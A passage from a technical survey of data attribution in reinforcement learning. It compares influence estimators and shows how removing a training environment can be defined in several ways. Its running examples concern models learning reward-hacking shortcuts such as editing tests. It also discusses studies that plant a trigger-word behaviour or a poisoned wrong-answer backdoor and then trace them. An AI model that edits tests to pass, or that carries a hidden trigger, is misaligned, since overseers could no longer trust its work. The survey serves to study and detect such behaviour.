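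$$(en)^{\alpha} - 1, \qquad \alpha = \frac{G\sqrt{L}\,\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2}$$

times the product of the sizes of the optimization matrices, where $e \approx 2.718$.

For 100 later rounds, the factor is about 0.06 if $\alpha$ is 0.01 and about 271 if $\alpha$ is 1. The sampling effect is therefore a minor correction when $\alpha$ is 0.01, but when $\alpha$ is 1 the theorem's bound is so loose that it is practically useless. Even in the first case, the error of a score can exceed 6%, because the 6% is relative to the product of the matrices' sizes. That product is the largest the optimization effect could be in any direction, and the effect of a particular occurrence on a particular behavior may be far smaller.

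The bound is much looser if the steps don't shrink. In a more general form, the sampling effect can add a relative amount $\rho$ in each round, and the factor is $(1+\rho)^n - 1$ if $\rho$ stays constant. With $\rho = 0.01$ and 100 rounds, this comes to 1.70 instead of 0.06. The paper lists a single learning rate for each task, so its experiments look closer to the constant case.

The theorem doesn't seem to apply to the simulated robot Ant, one of the test tasks. The measured curvature on Ant was about 2,400, and the learning rate was 0.0001. The listed settings include 20 passes over each round's data, so $M$ is at least 20 and $\eta_0$, matched to that learning rate in the first later round, is at least 0.002. This gives $\eta_0\Lambda \geq 4.8$, but the theorem requires a value below 1. If the sampling effect is small on Ant, the theorem can't explain why, and the evidence that it is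 small has to come from retraining.

### Tests on robots and a frozen lake

Removing one record from a robot's training data changes the final policy so little that randomness between training runs hides the effect. Liu, Tang and colleagues therefore used the linear datamodeling score, which tests a method on groups of records. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, add up the method's scores within each subset, and retrain without that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the measured changes. A method does well if it orders the subsets correctly. The test relies on the effects of individual records being roughly additive.

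*RL-IF* used this score in its two-round test on two robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. For each robot, the researchers drew 100 subsets of 4,096 samples, retrained 32 times without each subset, and averaged the resulting changes in validation loss. They then averaged the correlations over three seeds.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
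| RL-IF-opt, without the sampling term | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
| RL-IF, with the sampling term | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

Accounting for later optimization clearly improved on TracIn. The sampling term also made almost no difference to ordinary correlations, which take the sizes of the effects into account. Adding it changed the correlation from 0.179 to 0.180 for Ant and from 0.266 to 0.267 for HalfCheetah.

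The result was different on FrozenLake, a small navigation task, where the researchers compared the scores directly with leave-one-out effects estimated from 256 retraining runs with new rollouts. The correlation was 0.687 ± 0.041 for RL-IF, 0.461 ± 0.161 for RL-IF-opt and 0.538 ± 0.165 for TracIn. The sampling term appears to have helped, but the uncertainty is large. If the errors of the two RL-IF versions were independent, the difference of 0.226 would be only about 1.4 standard errors. The evidence for ranking TracIn above RL-IF-opt is even weaker.

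To explain the contrast, Liu, Tang and colleagues multiply the learning rate by the measured sensitivity of the data, $\sqrt{L}$, and divide by the curvature. This ratio is about 18,000 times as large on FrozenLake as on Ant. But the bound in their theorem does not divide by the curvature, and $\alpha$ grows with it. Without the division, the product is only about 10 times as large on FrozenLake as on Ant. The ratio may be a useful diagnostic, but three tasks are too few to show that it predicts when sampling matters. The tasks also differ in their optimizer. FrozenLake used plain gradient descent, for which the researchers derived RL-IF, while both robot tasks used Adam, which rescales each parameter's steps.

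### How far the robot results reach

The robot results are still the strongest evidence that ignoring changes in later data may do little harm, but they don't show that new rollouts made no difference to the retrained robots. The sampling term requires the probability of a whole record, meaning the robot's situation and its action, but the researchers used only the probability of the action. Their full estimator therefore leaves out how a changed policy brings the robot into different situations, which may be an important part of the sampling effect. The experiment shows that this version of the term adds nothing to the predictions. To measure the sampling effect, one would retrain twice without each subset, once with the logged second round and once with a new one, and compare the results.

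With only two rounds, removing a first-round record can change only the second round's data. No training data are collected after the second round, so the two estimators give second-round records identical scores by construction. In the one-parameter example, the sampling term made a difference of about 6% after one later round and 83% after ten.

The paper's language-model experiment doesn't test what the sampling term would add, because its filtering method, RINSE, uses only RL-IF-opt, here over windows of two rounds. The experiment does show that RL-IF-opt scores are useful. When Liu, Tang and colleagues used RINSE to train a 2.7-billion-parameter model to write less toxic text, it reached the baseline's level of toxicity more than three times as fast.

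Deleting an environment raises a further problem because an environment is much larger than a rollout record and may contribute thousands of occurrences throughout training. RL-IF would estimate their joint effect by adding up small changes around the original run. This sum omits the interaction between updates and data, which was 46 percentage points in the example of A and B. In the original run, the model also uses the shortcut 97.8% of the time, and small changes barely move a rate that high. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds of the shortcut would raise the rate by only about 0.2 points. Even if both matrices were calculated perfectly, a sum based on that slope would put A's total effect at about 23 points instead of 97.7.

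## Scores that look only a few steps ahead

Most attribution methods for reinforcement learning estimate how a rollout changes the model over the next update or the next few rounds, rather than through the end of training. In that time, the change has little or no effect on the data the model later generates and trains on. Developers can use these scores to decide what to train on next, but the scores are less useful for tracing a behavior in the finished model to its source if much of a rollout's effect comes later.

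### Scoring the current buffer

In PPO, a record consists of an action, the situation in which it was taken, the reward and the estimated advantage. Hu and colleagues treat each round separately. They score every record in the latest buffer, which holds the records collected for that round, by how much it contributed to the change in the policy. The buffer is already complete when the optimizer starts, so within the round, replaying the records and collecting them again give the same result.

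The score depends on a target $f$. To explain a particular action, Hu and colleagues use the log probability that the policy takes that action in a given situation. To explain performance, they use

$$f(\theta) = \operatorname{average}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat{A}(s,a)\big]$$

where the average runs over the records in the buffer, and $\hat{A}$ is the estimated advantage of action $a$ in situation $s$. This target rises when the policy makes better-than-average actions more likely. A record's score is TracIn restricted to one round, with $f$ and PPO's own objective in place of the two losses. A positive score means that training on the record moved the policy toward the target.

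As a check, Hu and colleagues took single rounds, removed the records with negative scores, and trained again from the same starting policy. The filtered data consistently gave a better policy. They then filtered in every round, which they call iterative influence-based filtering (IIF). On six games and control tasks, IIF matched the performance of standard training in 20–67% fewer rounds. Removing a similar share of records at random did much worse than removing none. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text, IIF discarded about half the data and cut the total running time to about a quarter. The time saved depends on the setup. When Liu, Tang and colleagues ran IIF with a different form of PPO on six tasks, it needed 53–86% as much data as standard training but took longer on two of the tasks.

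To save computation, IIF evaluates the gradients only at the start of the round. At that point, the policy part of a record's PPO gradient is the same as the record's own term in the gradient of $f$. The score therefore measures how well a record's gradient agrees with the average over its buffer, and the "harmful" records are those whose gradients oppose that average. If most advantage estimates are right, removing these records speeds up learning. But the performance target is built from the rewards, so it can't be used to detect a behavior that the rewards wrongly favor. A rewarded shortcut would count as helpful if its gradient agreed with the rest of the buffer. A developer investigating a shortcut would need the action target, or something like it.

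Even with that target, the scores depend on when in training the developer computes them. Hu and colleagues tracked how a simulated driver learned to slow down behind another car. Early on, the highest-scoring records were those where slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, almost regardless of the traffic. Later, they came mainly from moments when the driver was following another car. Once the driver had learned the habit, most scores were near zero and were largely noise. If a developer notices an unwanted behavior only at the end of training, scores from the last buffer may therefore be of little help in finding its origin.

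Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation. This seems too modest for a single round, since their filtering test directly carries out the counterfactual for groups of records. However, the scores do lack a counterfactual for later rounds.

### Three methods for language models

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) introduces I-PPO, which scores each rollout in the current buffer by comparing its gradient with a gradient computed from human-preferred solutions. I-PPO discards rollouts with negative scores and weights the rest by their scores. It needs no assumption about later rollouts because it scores rollouts only for the coming update and starts again with the next buffer.

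Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning*, define a training example's influence as the change in final training reward when the example is removed, which can include the effects of changes in later data. Their estimator, RFT-Inf, reduces to the agreement between the example's gradient and the average training gradient. It has no separate term for how removing the example would change the model's later rollouts.

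*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) scores prompts using rollouts that the initial model generated before training. This assumes that the current model is still close to the initial one. The paper's method, CROPI, selects prompts again at the start of each phase. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it sped up training 2.66-fold, measured in steps, while using 10% of the data per phase.

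Faster training is good evidence that these scores help select data. But a filter can work well if its scores are right on average about the next few updates, so faster training is weak evidence about what caused a particular behavior.

### Letting later data respond for a limited time

Rege gives short windows an exact meaning by defining a series of targets between replay and recollection. After the change in round $t$, later data respond to it for $L$ rounds, and from then on they follow the distribution that the unchanged learner would produce. Write $K_\theta(z_s)$ for the probability that a learner with parameters $\theta$ produces the interaction $z_s$, given the history so far. Let $\theta_s^\varepsilon$ and $\theta_s$ be the parameters that the changed and unchanged learners would have in round $s$ after training on the same history. A continuation $c$ then has probability

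$$Q_\varepsilon^{L}(c \mid h) = \prod_{s=t+1}^{t+L} K_{\theta_s^\varepsilon}(z_s)\; \prod_{s=t+L+1}^{T} K_{\theta_s}(z_s)$$

and the expected final behavior is

$$\Psi_\varepsilon^{L}(h) = \sum_c Q_\varepsilon^{L}(c \mid h)\, B_\varepsilon(h,c)$$

A developer could do this by training two copies of the model, one with the change and one without, on every rollout. The changed copy generates the rollouts for $L$ rounds, and the unchanged copy generates the rest. The developer then measures the changed copy's behavior at the end of training. Setting $L = 0$ gives the average replay result, and setting $L = T - t$ gives full recollection. In the two-round bandit, the influence of the first pull is −0.012 for $L = 0$ and +0.246 for $L = 1$.

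The changed copy keeps learning until the end of training, so only the response of the data is cut short. Hu and colleagues' scores also stop measuring the behavior at the end of the round. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* follows the learner across rounds but still sets $L = 0$.

Let $I^L(h)$ be the derivative of $\Psi_\varepsilon^L(h)$ at $\varepsilon = 0$. Rege proves that its error is the sum of the contributions of the rounds after the window, and bounds each contribution by a product of three factors:

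$$\big|\,I^{\text{int}}(h) - I^{L}(h)\,\big| \;\le\; \sum_{s=t+L+1}^{T} E\big[\,m_s\, d_s\, v_s \mid h\,\big]$$

These are general forms of the three factors behind the small-step bound. The factor $m_s$ is how far the change has moved the parameters by round $s$, per unit of weight. The factor $d_s$ is how strongly that round's data respond to such a shift, and $v_s$ is how much the expected final behavior can vary with what happens in the round. A short window is safe if, in every round after the window, at least one factor is small enough to keep the total below the error the developer will accept.

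The first factor shrinks if training pulls the two copies back together. If each round reduces the distance between them by 20% and the other two factors stay constant, then in a long run the rounds after the tenth account for about 11% of the bound, and those after the twentieth for about 1%. But if the distance stays the same and 1,000 rounds remain, a ten-round window covers only 1% of the bound.

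The example of environments A and B does not meet these conditions. Suppose the trainer finishes A and then draws one group from B in each of 1,000 rounds, with the same numbers as before. Removing A's updates lowers the final shortcut rate from 97.8% to 45.8% in replay and to 0.1% in full recollection. If the changed model generates only the first 10 groups, the final rate is about 44%. The rate falls to about 30% with 100 groups and about 3% with 500.

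A delay would make short windows even less informative. If 1,000 rounds of unrelated tasks came between A and B, a window of 1,000 rounds after A would still give the replay result, because the unchanged copy would write all of B's rollouts. A developer therefore can't choose $L$ just by checking that little changes in the early rounds, since later rounds may still matter. Rege's rule is to choose the smallest $L$ for which the bound on the remaining rounds is below a chosen tolerance. This is sound for small changes in weight, but it requires limits on all three factors for the rounds the developer hoped not to study.

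### Records that help later

A record's effect can change sign as the window grows. In the simulated task LunarLander, where an agent learns to land a spacecraft, Liu, Tang and colleagues removed records from training and measured the effect after different numbers of rounds. Two records appeared harmful at first but proved beneficial in the long run, which they explain can happen when a record stabilizes the lander. They also report the reverse, where a record looks good at first but turns out to be harmful. A filter like IIF would discard some records that later benefit the agent.

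Two records don't show how often this happens, but Liu, Tang and colleagues also found a systematic bias in short-term scores, which tended to overestimate the long-term value of records from late in an episode. A developer who ranks records by these scores would therefore make errors that don't average out over many records.

New rollouts are only part of the cause of these errors. In another experiment, Liu, Tang and colleagues kept all later rollouts fixed and compared TracIn with retraining over one to five rounds. TracIn agreed well with retraining over one round but failed over longer periods. RL-IF, which follows a change through later updates, remained much more accurate. Short-term scores are therefore inaccurate partly because they leave out later optimization, which would also be a problem in supervised learning.

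Looking further ahead can improve training. RINSE, the filter that scores records over windows of several rounds, reached a higher peak return than IIF on all six tasks when both discarded the same share of records, but the size of the advantage varied greatly. On the walking robot Ant, the average peak was 1,643 for RINSE and 862 for IIF, with large uncertainty. On LunarLander, the task with the misjudged records, it was 195.3 for RINSE and 195.0 for IIF, so misjudging some records does not necessarily do much harm to training as a whole.

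Liu, Tang and colleagues also varied RINSE's window from one to ten rounds on two robots. The benefit leveled off at about four or five rounds, and the longest windows sometimes did slightly worse. RINSE retrains on stored rollouts, and the longer the window, the less those rollouts resemble what the retrained policy would produce. The leveling off therefore doesn't show that a record's influence ends after five rounds.

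### A planted behavior

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution scores on a behavior with a known cause. Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". The model first learned the association from 10 examples in 200 steps of supervised training, then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus reward if they contained QZXBT, and the rollouts that received the bonus were the known cause. Nautiyal ran the test, released as BehaviorTrace, with three seeds.

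The first test computed one gradient for each training step and compared it with the gradient of producing QZXBT. Each method ranked all rollouts, and its precision was the share of the top N that were bonus rollouts, where N is the total number of bonus rollouts. Nautiyal also ranked the steps by gradient size alone. The table includes a second test, on single rollouts, which uses a different measure.

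| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All steps (precision)** | | | |
| Similarity to the behavior's gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| **Early steps with a nonzero gradient (precision)** | | | |
| Similarity to the behavior's gradient | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.460 |
| Gradient size only | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.450 |
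| Chance | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |
| **Single rollouts (share of pairs ranked correctly)** | | | |
| Similarity to the behavior's gradient | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size only | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
| Chance | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Over all steps, ranking by gradient size scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance, and on two of the three seeds it matched or beat every method that used the behavior's gradient. This is because GRPO learns only from groups with mixed rewards, and the bonus creates such groups. Gradient size therefore identifies the steps in which the model learned anything at all. Among the early steps with a nonzero gradient, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. Because all 16 rollouts in a step shared one gradient, even a perfect ranking of the steps would have scored only about 0.11 above chance.

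A baseline that always picked the most recent rollouts scored zero over all steps, because the bonus had ended long before. This result follows from the design of the test, but it illustrates that scoring only the latest buffer can't identify a cause from earlier in training.

The second test required a gradient for each rollout, but the training logs stored only hashes of the text, so Nautiyal sampled new responses from the model at step 100. The test checked whether the scores ranked responses with QZXBT above responses without it in the same group. At first, a simple measure of fluency, the average log probability of a response's tokens, did at least as well as any gradient method. The model already used the word in 82–93% of responses, so responses without it tended to have a low probability.

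Nautiyal adjusted the rollout figures in the table for fluency. Gradient size separated the responses on seed 0, similarity to the behavior's gradient did so on seed 1, and both did on seed 2. On a new sample of responses from the seed 1 model, the similarity score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is compatible with chance. Nautiyal had specified in advance that similarity should clearly beat both chance and gradient size, but it did so on none of the three seeds.

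The one consistent positive result came from the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone. It pointed partly in the same direction as a target built from places where the word occurred in real responses, with cosine similarities of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. The similarity was near zero or negative when the target put the word at the start of a reply. Scoring the relevant tokens may therefore work better than scoring whole rollouts, at least when the behavior is confined to a few tokens.

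### What removing the rollouts meant

To check that the bonus rollouts taught the behavior, Nautiyal relied on retraining results from an earlier, closely matched setup in which the bonus applied throughout training. Nautiyal measured the share of 20 test prompts on which the model produced QZXBT. Removing the bonus rollouts lowered this share by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts at random did not change it.

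This is reasonable evidence that the bonus rollouts mattered as a group, but the paper doesn't state how Nautiyal removed them. If the rerun trained on the stored rollouts without the bonus ones, the drop is a replay effect. If it generated new rollouts, the old ones weren't there to remove. Nautiyal could instead have removed the new rollouts at the same positions in training, though many of those might not have qualified for the bonus. Or he could have removed every new rollout that qualified, which is closer to recollection without the bonus rule. The share of the drop that passed through later data could be very different in each case.

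The comparison with random removal is also less decisive than it looks from the zeros. On seed 0, the share was still about 0.65 after removal, so it must have been about 1.00 before. Random removal could have weakened the behavior a little without lowering the share from its maximum. Some of the randomly chosen rollouts may also have belonged to groups with uniform rewards, which contribute nothing to training. A stricter control would remove rollouts with equally large gradients. With 20 prompts, the smallest of the three drops amounts to three answers. These runs also predate the integrity checks that later caught a run silently resuming from an old checkpoint.

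### Faults that frozen data would not cure

Most of the failures in BehaviorTrace would remain if the model had trained on a fixed dataset. No method can separate rollouts that share one gradient, and a target built in the wrong context gives misleading scores wherever the data came from. Nautiyal also found that an early version of the software recorded only the first 65,536 parameters, which excluded the trigger tokens. Gradient size is also a problem in supervised learning, where examples with large losses can dominate influence scores, although in BehaviorTrace GRPO determines which rollouts dominate.

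Self-generated data contribute to the fluency problem because a model that has learned the behavior writes few responses without it. This makes the test hard to interpret, but it is separate from the effect of one rollout on later ones. Two samples from the same model differ because of ordinary sampling variation. The trained models also differed between seeds, producing QZXBT on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. Early differences may have grown as each model trained on its own answers, but the experiment can't separate this effect from other randomness in training.

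BehaviorTrace doesn't measure how much accuracy the scores lose by ignoring later data, because none of its tests compares replaying the recorded rollouts with collecting new ones. Correcting the faults it found would not remove that loss.

The results come from one small model and one planted token. The supervised warm-up had already taught the model the association before any rollout received a bonus. Searching the rollouts for QZXBT would have identified the cause almost perfectly, but developers most need attribution when the cause doesn't resemble the behavior. Other behaviors may not be harder to trace, though. A single word contributes little to the gradient of a long response, so a habit that affects the whole response, such as flattery, might leave a stronger trace.

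## What counts as removing an environment

The meaning of removal was ambiguous in Nautiyal's test, and it is more ambiguous for a whole environment. A developer who asks what the final model would do "without environment A" hasn't specified which training run to compare it with. That run depends on four further choices, each of which can change the answer.

### Four choices

An environment consists of tasks and a scorer, and training on it produces updates. Deleting environment A's tasks removes all three. The developer could also keep the tasks but give every answer the same reward, or keep both tasks and rewards but skip the updates. In plain GRPO, constant rewards and skipped updates have nearly the same effect, because groups with uniform rewards have zero advantages. The only difference is that with constant rewards, the penalty for moving away from the reference model still applies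 to A's rollouts. The difference is larger with dynamic sampling, which discards groups with uniform rewards. A constant reward then gives A's places in the batch to other environments, as deleting the tasks would. If the developer only skips the updates, A's groups keep their places and the model learns nothing from them.

A developer who plans to repair A needs a different comparison, in which A stays in training but its scorer rejects edited tests. The repaired tasks would still teach the model to write code. In a group that contains both honest solutions and rollouts that edit tests, the rollouts that edit tests would get a negative advantage. Repairing A could therefore reduce test editing more than deleting A would.

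The developer must also decide what happens to the training steps that A used. If A supplied a fifth of the data, the new run can be a fifth shorter, or it can stay the same length and replace A's data with more from the remaining environments or with a neutral substitute. A shorter run has fewer updates, and using more data from the other environments changes how much the model learns from them. A substitute avoids both problems only if it has no effect on the behavior, which is hard to check in advance.

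The measured effect of removing an environment depends on where the removal starts, because a behavior can persist after the training that caused it has ended. In the earlier version of the example where the trainer finishes A before starting B, removing A from the beginning of training lowers the final shortcut rate from 97.8% to 0.1%. Restarting from a checkpoint saved between A and B and removing A from there changes nothing, since no tasks from A remain. Starting from a checkpoint uses less compute, but it measures only the effect of training on A after that checkpoint.

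Finally, the selection of the remaining tasks may or may not react to the removal. In the example with dynamic sampling, removing A raises environment C's share of the batch from 64% to 99%, because few of B's groups still pass the filter. The developer could instead keep the logged list of tasks and have the changed model write new answers to them. C would then keep its 64%, and the model would learn almost nothing from B's tasks, which would fill the other 36%. An estimate of A's effect on the model's skill at C's tasks would therefore include A's displacement of about a third of C's training if the filter reacts, but not if the task list is fixed.

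### One environment, two verdicts

The choice of replacement can reverse the conclusion about A, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each training step on A adds 0.01 to the log-odds of test editing, each step on B adds 0.05, and each step on C, which now penalizes test editing, subtracts 0.01. The model starts at log-odds of −4, a rate of 1.8%, and trains for 100 steps on each environment.

| Run | Steps on A, B and C | Final rate of test editing | Change from original |
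|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 100, 100 | 73% | |
| Without A, shorter run | 0, 100, 100 | 50% | −23 points |
| Without A, more of B and C | 0, 150, 150 | 88% | +15 points |
| Without A, more of C only | 0, 100, 200 | 27% | −46 points |

In the shorter run, removing A reduces test editing, so A appears to cause it. When B and C share the freed steps equally, removing A increases test editing, and A appears to prevent it. Both results are correct. The shorter run compares A with no training, while the run with more of B and C compares it with their average effect of +0.02 per step, which is twice A's. A developer who plans to delete A and keep the length of training the same needs the second comparison, which shows that deleting A increases test editing.

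The choice of replacement matters more with real environments because their effects per step aren't fixed. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) tested a procedure for choosing training environments for agents that handle both images and text. The procedure avoids environments that are redundant or conflict with one another. The chosen mixture gave a relative gain of 40.3% over the base model on environments outside the training set. The gain fell to 25.3% without the control for redundancy and to 2.8% without the control for conflict. These results suggest that an environment's contribution depends heavily on the rest of the mixture, but they don't measure the effect of any single environment because the tests changed the selection rule.

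### Vague interventions

Epidemiologists have argued about a similar problem. The statement that obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year seems to mean that 100,000 fewer people would die if there were no obesity. Hernán and Taubman objected in 2008 that the number depends on how people would lose weight, since exercise and liposuction may affect mortality differently. They consider the effect of obesity ill defined until someone specifies the method. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* adds that even "had there been no obesity" is ambiguous, because losing weight from the waist probably has different consequences from losing it from the hips. According to *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, the argument implies that one should blame things people can change, such as how much soda they drink.

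*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* criticizes this position because it would stop researchers from calling states such as obesity or high cholesterol causes, although epidemiology has studied such causes successfully. The criticism applies less strongly to training environments. Researchers can't remove obesity as such, but a developer can carry out any of the versions of removal described above and only has to state which one. If the effect has the same direction under every version that matters for a decision, "A contributed to the behavior" is a fair summary, but in the calculation above the direction depends on the version.

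Li and colleagues, who ask researchers to name a behavior, an intervention and a training process, express influence as a formula. If the intervention on training example $k$ leads to a counterfactual model with parameters $\theta_k^{\text{cf}}$, the example's influence on the behavior $B$ for a test input $q$ is

$$I(q,k) = E\big[\,B(q;\theta_k^{\text{cf}}) - B(q;\theta)\,\big]$$

where $\theta$ are the parameters of the original model and the average covers any randomness in training. In their test on clothing images from the FashionMNIST dataset, they changed one part of the definition at a time. The classifier's loss had a single lowest point, and for each of 1,000 test images they ranked 1,000 training images by influence. The table gives the agreement between rankings as Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones.

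| Part of the definition | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Loss, and lead of the correct class over its strongest rival | 0.747 |
| Behavior | Loss, and raw score of the correct class | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removing the image, and giving it a weight of 0.00001 more | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removing the image, and giving it a weight of 0.1 more | 0.771 |
| Training process | One training step, and five steps | 0.957 |
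| Training process | One training step, and full re-optimization | 0.043 |

Two definitions can also rank data similarly but disagree about the signs of the scores. With the smallest extra weight, τ was 0.980, but the signs matched for only 78% of the images. Shifting all the scores under one definition by the same amount would produce this pattern. The sign matters more than the rank to a developer deciding whether to keep a piece of data.

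On a small neural network for photographs, removal and extra weight gave almost unrelated rankings, with τ of −0.05 and 0.06 for two sizes of extra weight. The loss of such a network has no single lowest point, so part of the disagreement may come from where re-optimization stops. Still, the good agreement between removal and a small extra weight in the FashionMNIST test may not carry over to language models.

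The definition of the behavior mattered in a language model too. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to answer wrongly when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. They used TracIn to look for these planted examples. When they defined the behavior as a high score for the wrong answer on prompts with both the phrase and the context, TracIn's average precision was 0.872, compared with about 0.1 for random guessing. Removing the top-ranked tenth of the data and retraining lowered the rate of wrong answers on such prompts from 81% to 5%. With three other choices of prompt and target answer, average precision was at most 0.309. Removal is much simpler in supervised training like this, but the choice of behavior matters in reinforcement learning as well.

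Rege describes attribution in adaptive learning along three similar axes: the unit, the treatment of later data, and the target. Rege's own quantity uses a single occurrence, full re-collection of later data, and the final model. The axes don't cover what replaces the freed training steps or when the removal starts, because a single occurrence requires neither choice. Setting its weight to zero leaves its place in the schedule filled, and its round determines when the change begins. Both choices arise only when the unit is an environment that supplies data throughout training.

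### Why the effects of single rollouts don't add up

Adding up the estimated influence of every rollout from A may not give the effect of removing A. Influence functions for supervised learning add individual estimates in this way, but Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that the additivity comes from the approximation. The true effects of retraining needn't add up. For example, removing one of several similar examples may change little even if removing them all would change a lot.

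Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how much this matters. They trained simple classifiers on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups of examples from each. The groups contained 0.25% to 25% of the data, and most consisted of similar examples. The predicted and actual effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions were usually too small. This is encouraging for ranking environments, because an environment is also a large group of related examples. However, Koh and colleagues prove that neither the correlation nor the underestimation holds in general, and their datasets were fixed, unlike self-generated rollouts.

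Heo and colleagues correct the sum by adding a term for each pair of examples. Let $u_i$ be the estimated shift in parameters associated with example $i$, and let $u_S$ be the sum of these shifts over the group $S$. With $N$ training examples and a behavior $f$, the estimated effect of removing the group is

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\, u_S^\top H_f\, u_S$$

where $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. The first part is the ordinary sum. The second part accounts for the fact that examples which push the model in similar directions have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. In six tests, on models up to the size of a small image network, this estimate matched retraining substantially better than the sum alone. But it, too, assumes that the other data stay the same.

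A further problem arises when the model writes its own data. Suppose A contributes two rollouts to a run. Each rewarded use of a shortcut multiplies the odds of using it again by 9, and a rollout without the shortcut changes nothing. The model starts with a 10% chance of using the shortcut. In the logged run it uses the shortcut both times, so the chance rises to 50% and then to 90%.

If the second rollout had produced no update, the chance would have stayed at 50%, so removing that update lowers the final chance by 40 points. To measure the effect of removing the first update, we have to let the model write the second rollout again. With the first update in place, the model uses the shortcut in half of the possible second rollouts, and its final chance averages 70%. Without that update, its chance is 10% before the second rollout and averages 14% after it. Removing the first update therefore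 lowers the average final chance by 56 points.

The two effects add up to 96 points, more than the 90% chance the model ended with. Removing both updates would lower that chance to 10%, a loss of 80 points. The sum is 16 points too large because part of the first rollout's effect passes through the second round, where it makes another shortcut more likely and that shortcut gets rewarded. The second rollout's score already includes what the model learned in that round, so the sum counts some of that learning twice. In Koh and colleagues' tests, the sums were usually too small instead, and a developer can't tell in general which error will dominate.

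The two scores also start from different histories, because the second rollout's score applies to a model that has already learned from the first. Without the first update, the second rollout might not contain a shortcut at all. A list of logged rollouts to delete therefore works in replay, but a new training run needs a rule, such as "skip every update from A".

The contributions from each round can be added when the change is very small and the developer averages over many runs. If a rule reduces the weight of every update from A by a tiny amount, then by the chain rule, the change in expected final behavior is the sum of the average contributions from each round. Full removal is a much larger change, and in the earlier example where A comes before B, extrapolating to it from small changes gave a total effect of about 23 points instead of 97.7.

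### Removing whole games from a training mixture

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) is a rare example of leaving whole environments out of reinforcement learning one at a time. Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on four games: guessing a number, Hangman, word ladders (turning one word into another letter by letter), and the secretary problem (seeing candidates one by one and deciding when to stop). The model played ten rounds in a row with a hidden regularity, such as a secret number that was always one of the same three, and its reward was the total score. They then trained four more models, each on three of the games, and tested each model on the game it had not seen.

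Their setup determines all four choices. They removed the game's tasks and rewards completely, from the start of reinforcement learning. The full run lasted about 850 steps, and the runs with three games lasted about 650, close to three quarters as many. If the trainer drew the games equally often, each remaining game got about as much training as in the full run, and nothing replaced the missing one. The trainer drew tasks at random, so task selection did not depend on the model's performance. Every model generated its own rollouts, so the runs correspond to recollection.

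To test whether skills transfer to new games, Mittal and colleagues compared these models with the untrained one. Measuring the leave-one-out effect requires comparing them with the model trained on all four games, which they tested under the same conditions. The table shows the models' scores together, and a perfect score would be close to 10.

| Game | No training | Trained without this game | Trained on all four | Effect of removing the game |
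|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 | −4.35 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 | −2.90 |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 | −3.74 |
| Secretary problem | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 | −4.70 |

When a game was left out of the training mixture, the model improved on that game only 2% to 25% as much as it did when trained on all four. Another 200 steps on the remaining games might have changed these numbers somewhat, but would probably not have closed such large gaps. Each game therefore seems to have been the main source of skill at that game, although there was only one run for each missing game.

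Another of their comparisons in effect removes three games and gives the freed steps to the fourth. A model trained for about 1,000 steps on the secretary problem alone scored 7.19 on it, while the model trained on all four games scored 9.54. The four-game model probably spent only a quarter of its 850 steps on that problem. The single-game model also trained on a third regularity that wasn't in the test, which may explain part of the difference. But the result suggests that the other games contributed something that more practice on the secretary problem couldn't replace.

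The published tests leave out the comparisons that matter most for tracing an unwanted behavior. Each of the four models was tested only on the game left out of its training, where a large effect is unsurprising. A developer who finds an unwanted behavior in one environment needs to know how removing each of the others would change it. Four games give 16 pairings of a removed game with a tested game, and the published scores cover only the four in which both are the same game.

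### Goblins before and after they spread

In OpenAI's creature-word case, the meaning of removing an environment depends on when the removal starts. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. These figures show where the word appeared, but not how the model learned to use it. The personality's instructions also asked for playful language, so some of the difference would exist even if training had never rewarded goblins.

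The reward comparison is better evidence about training, since the Nerdy reward favored creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. But it doesn't establish how much the reward changed the model, because OpenAI published neither the size of the advantage nor a model trained without the reward.

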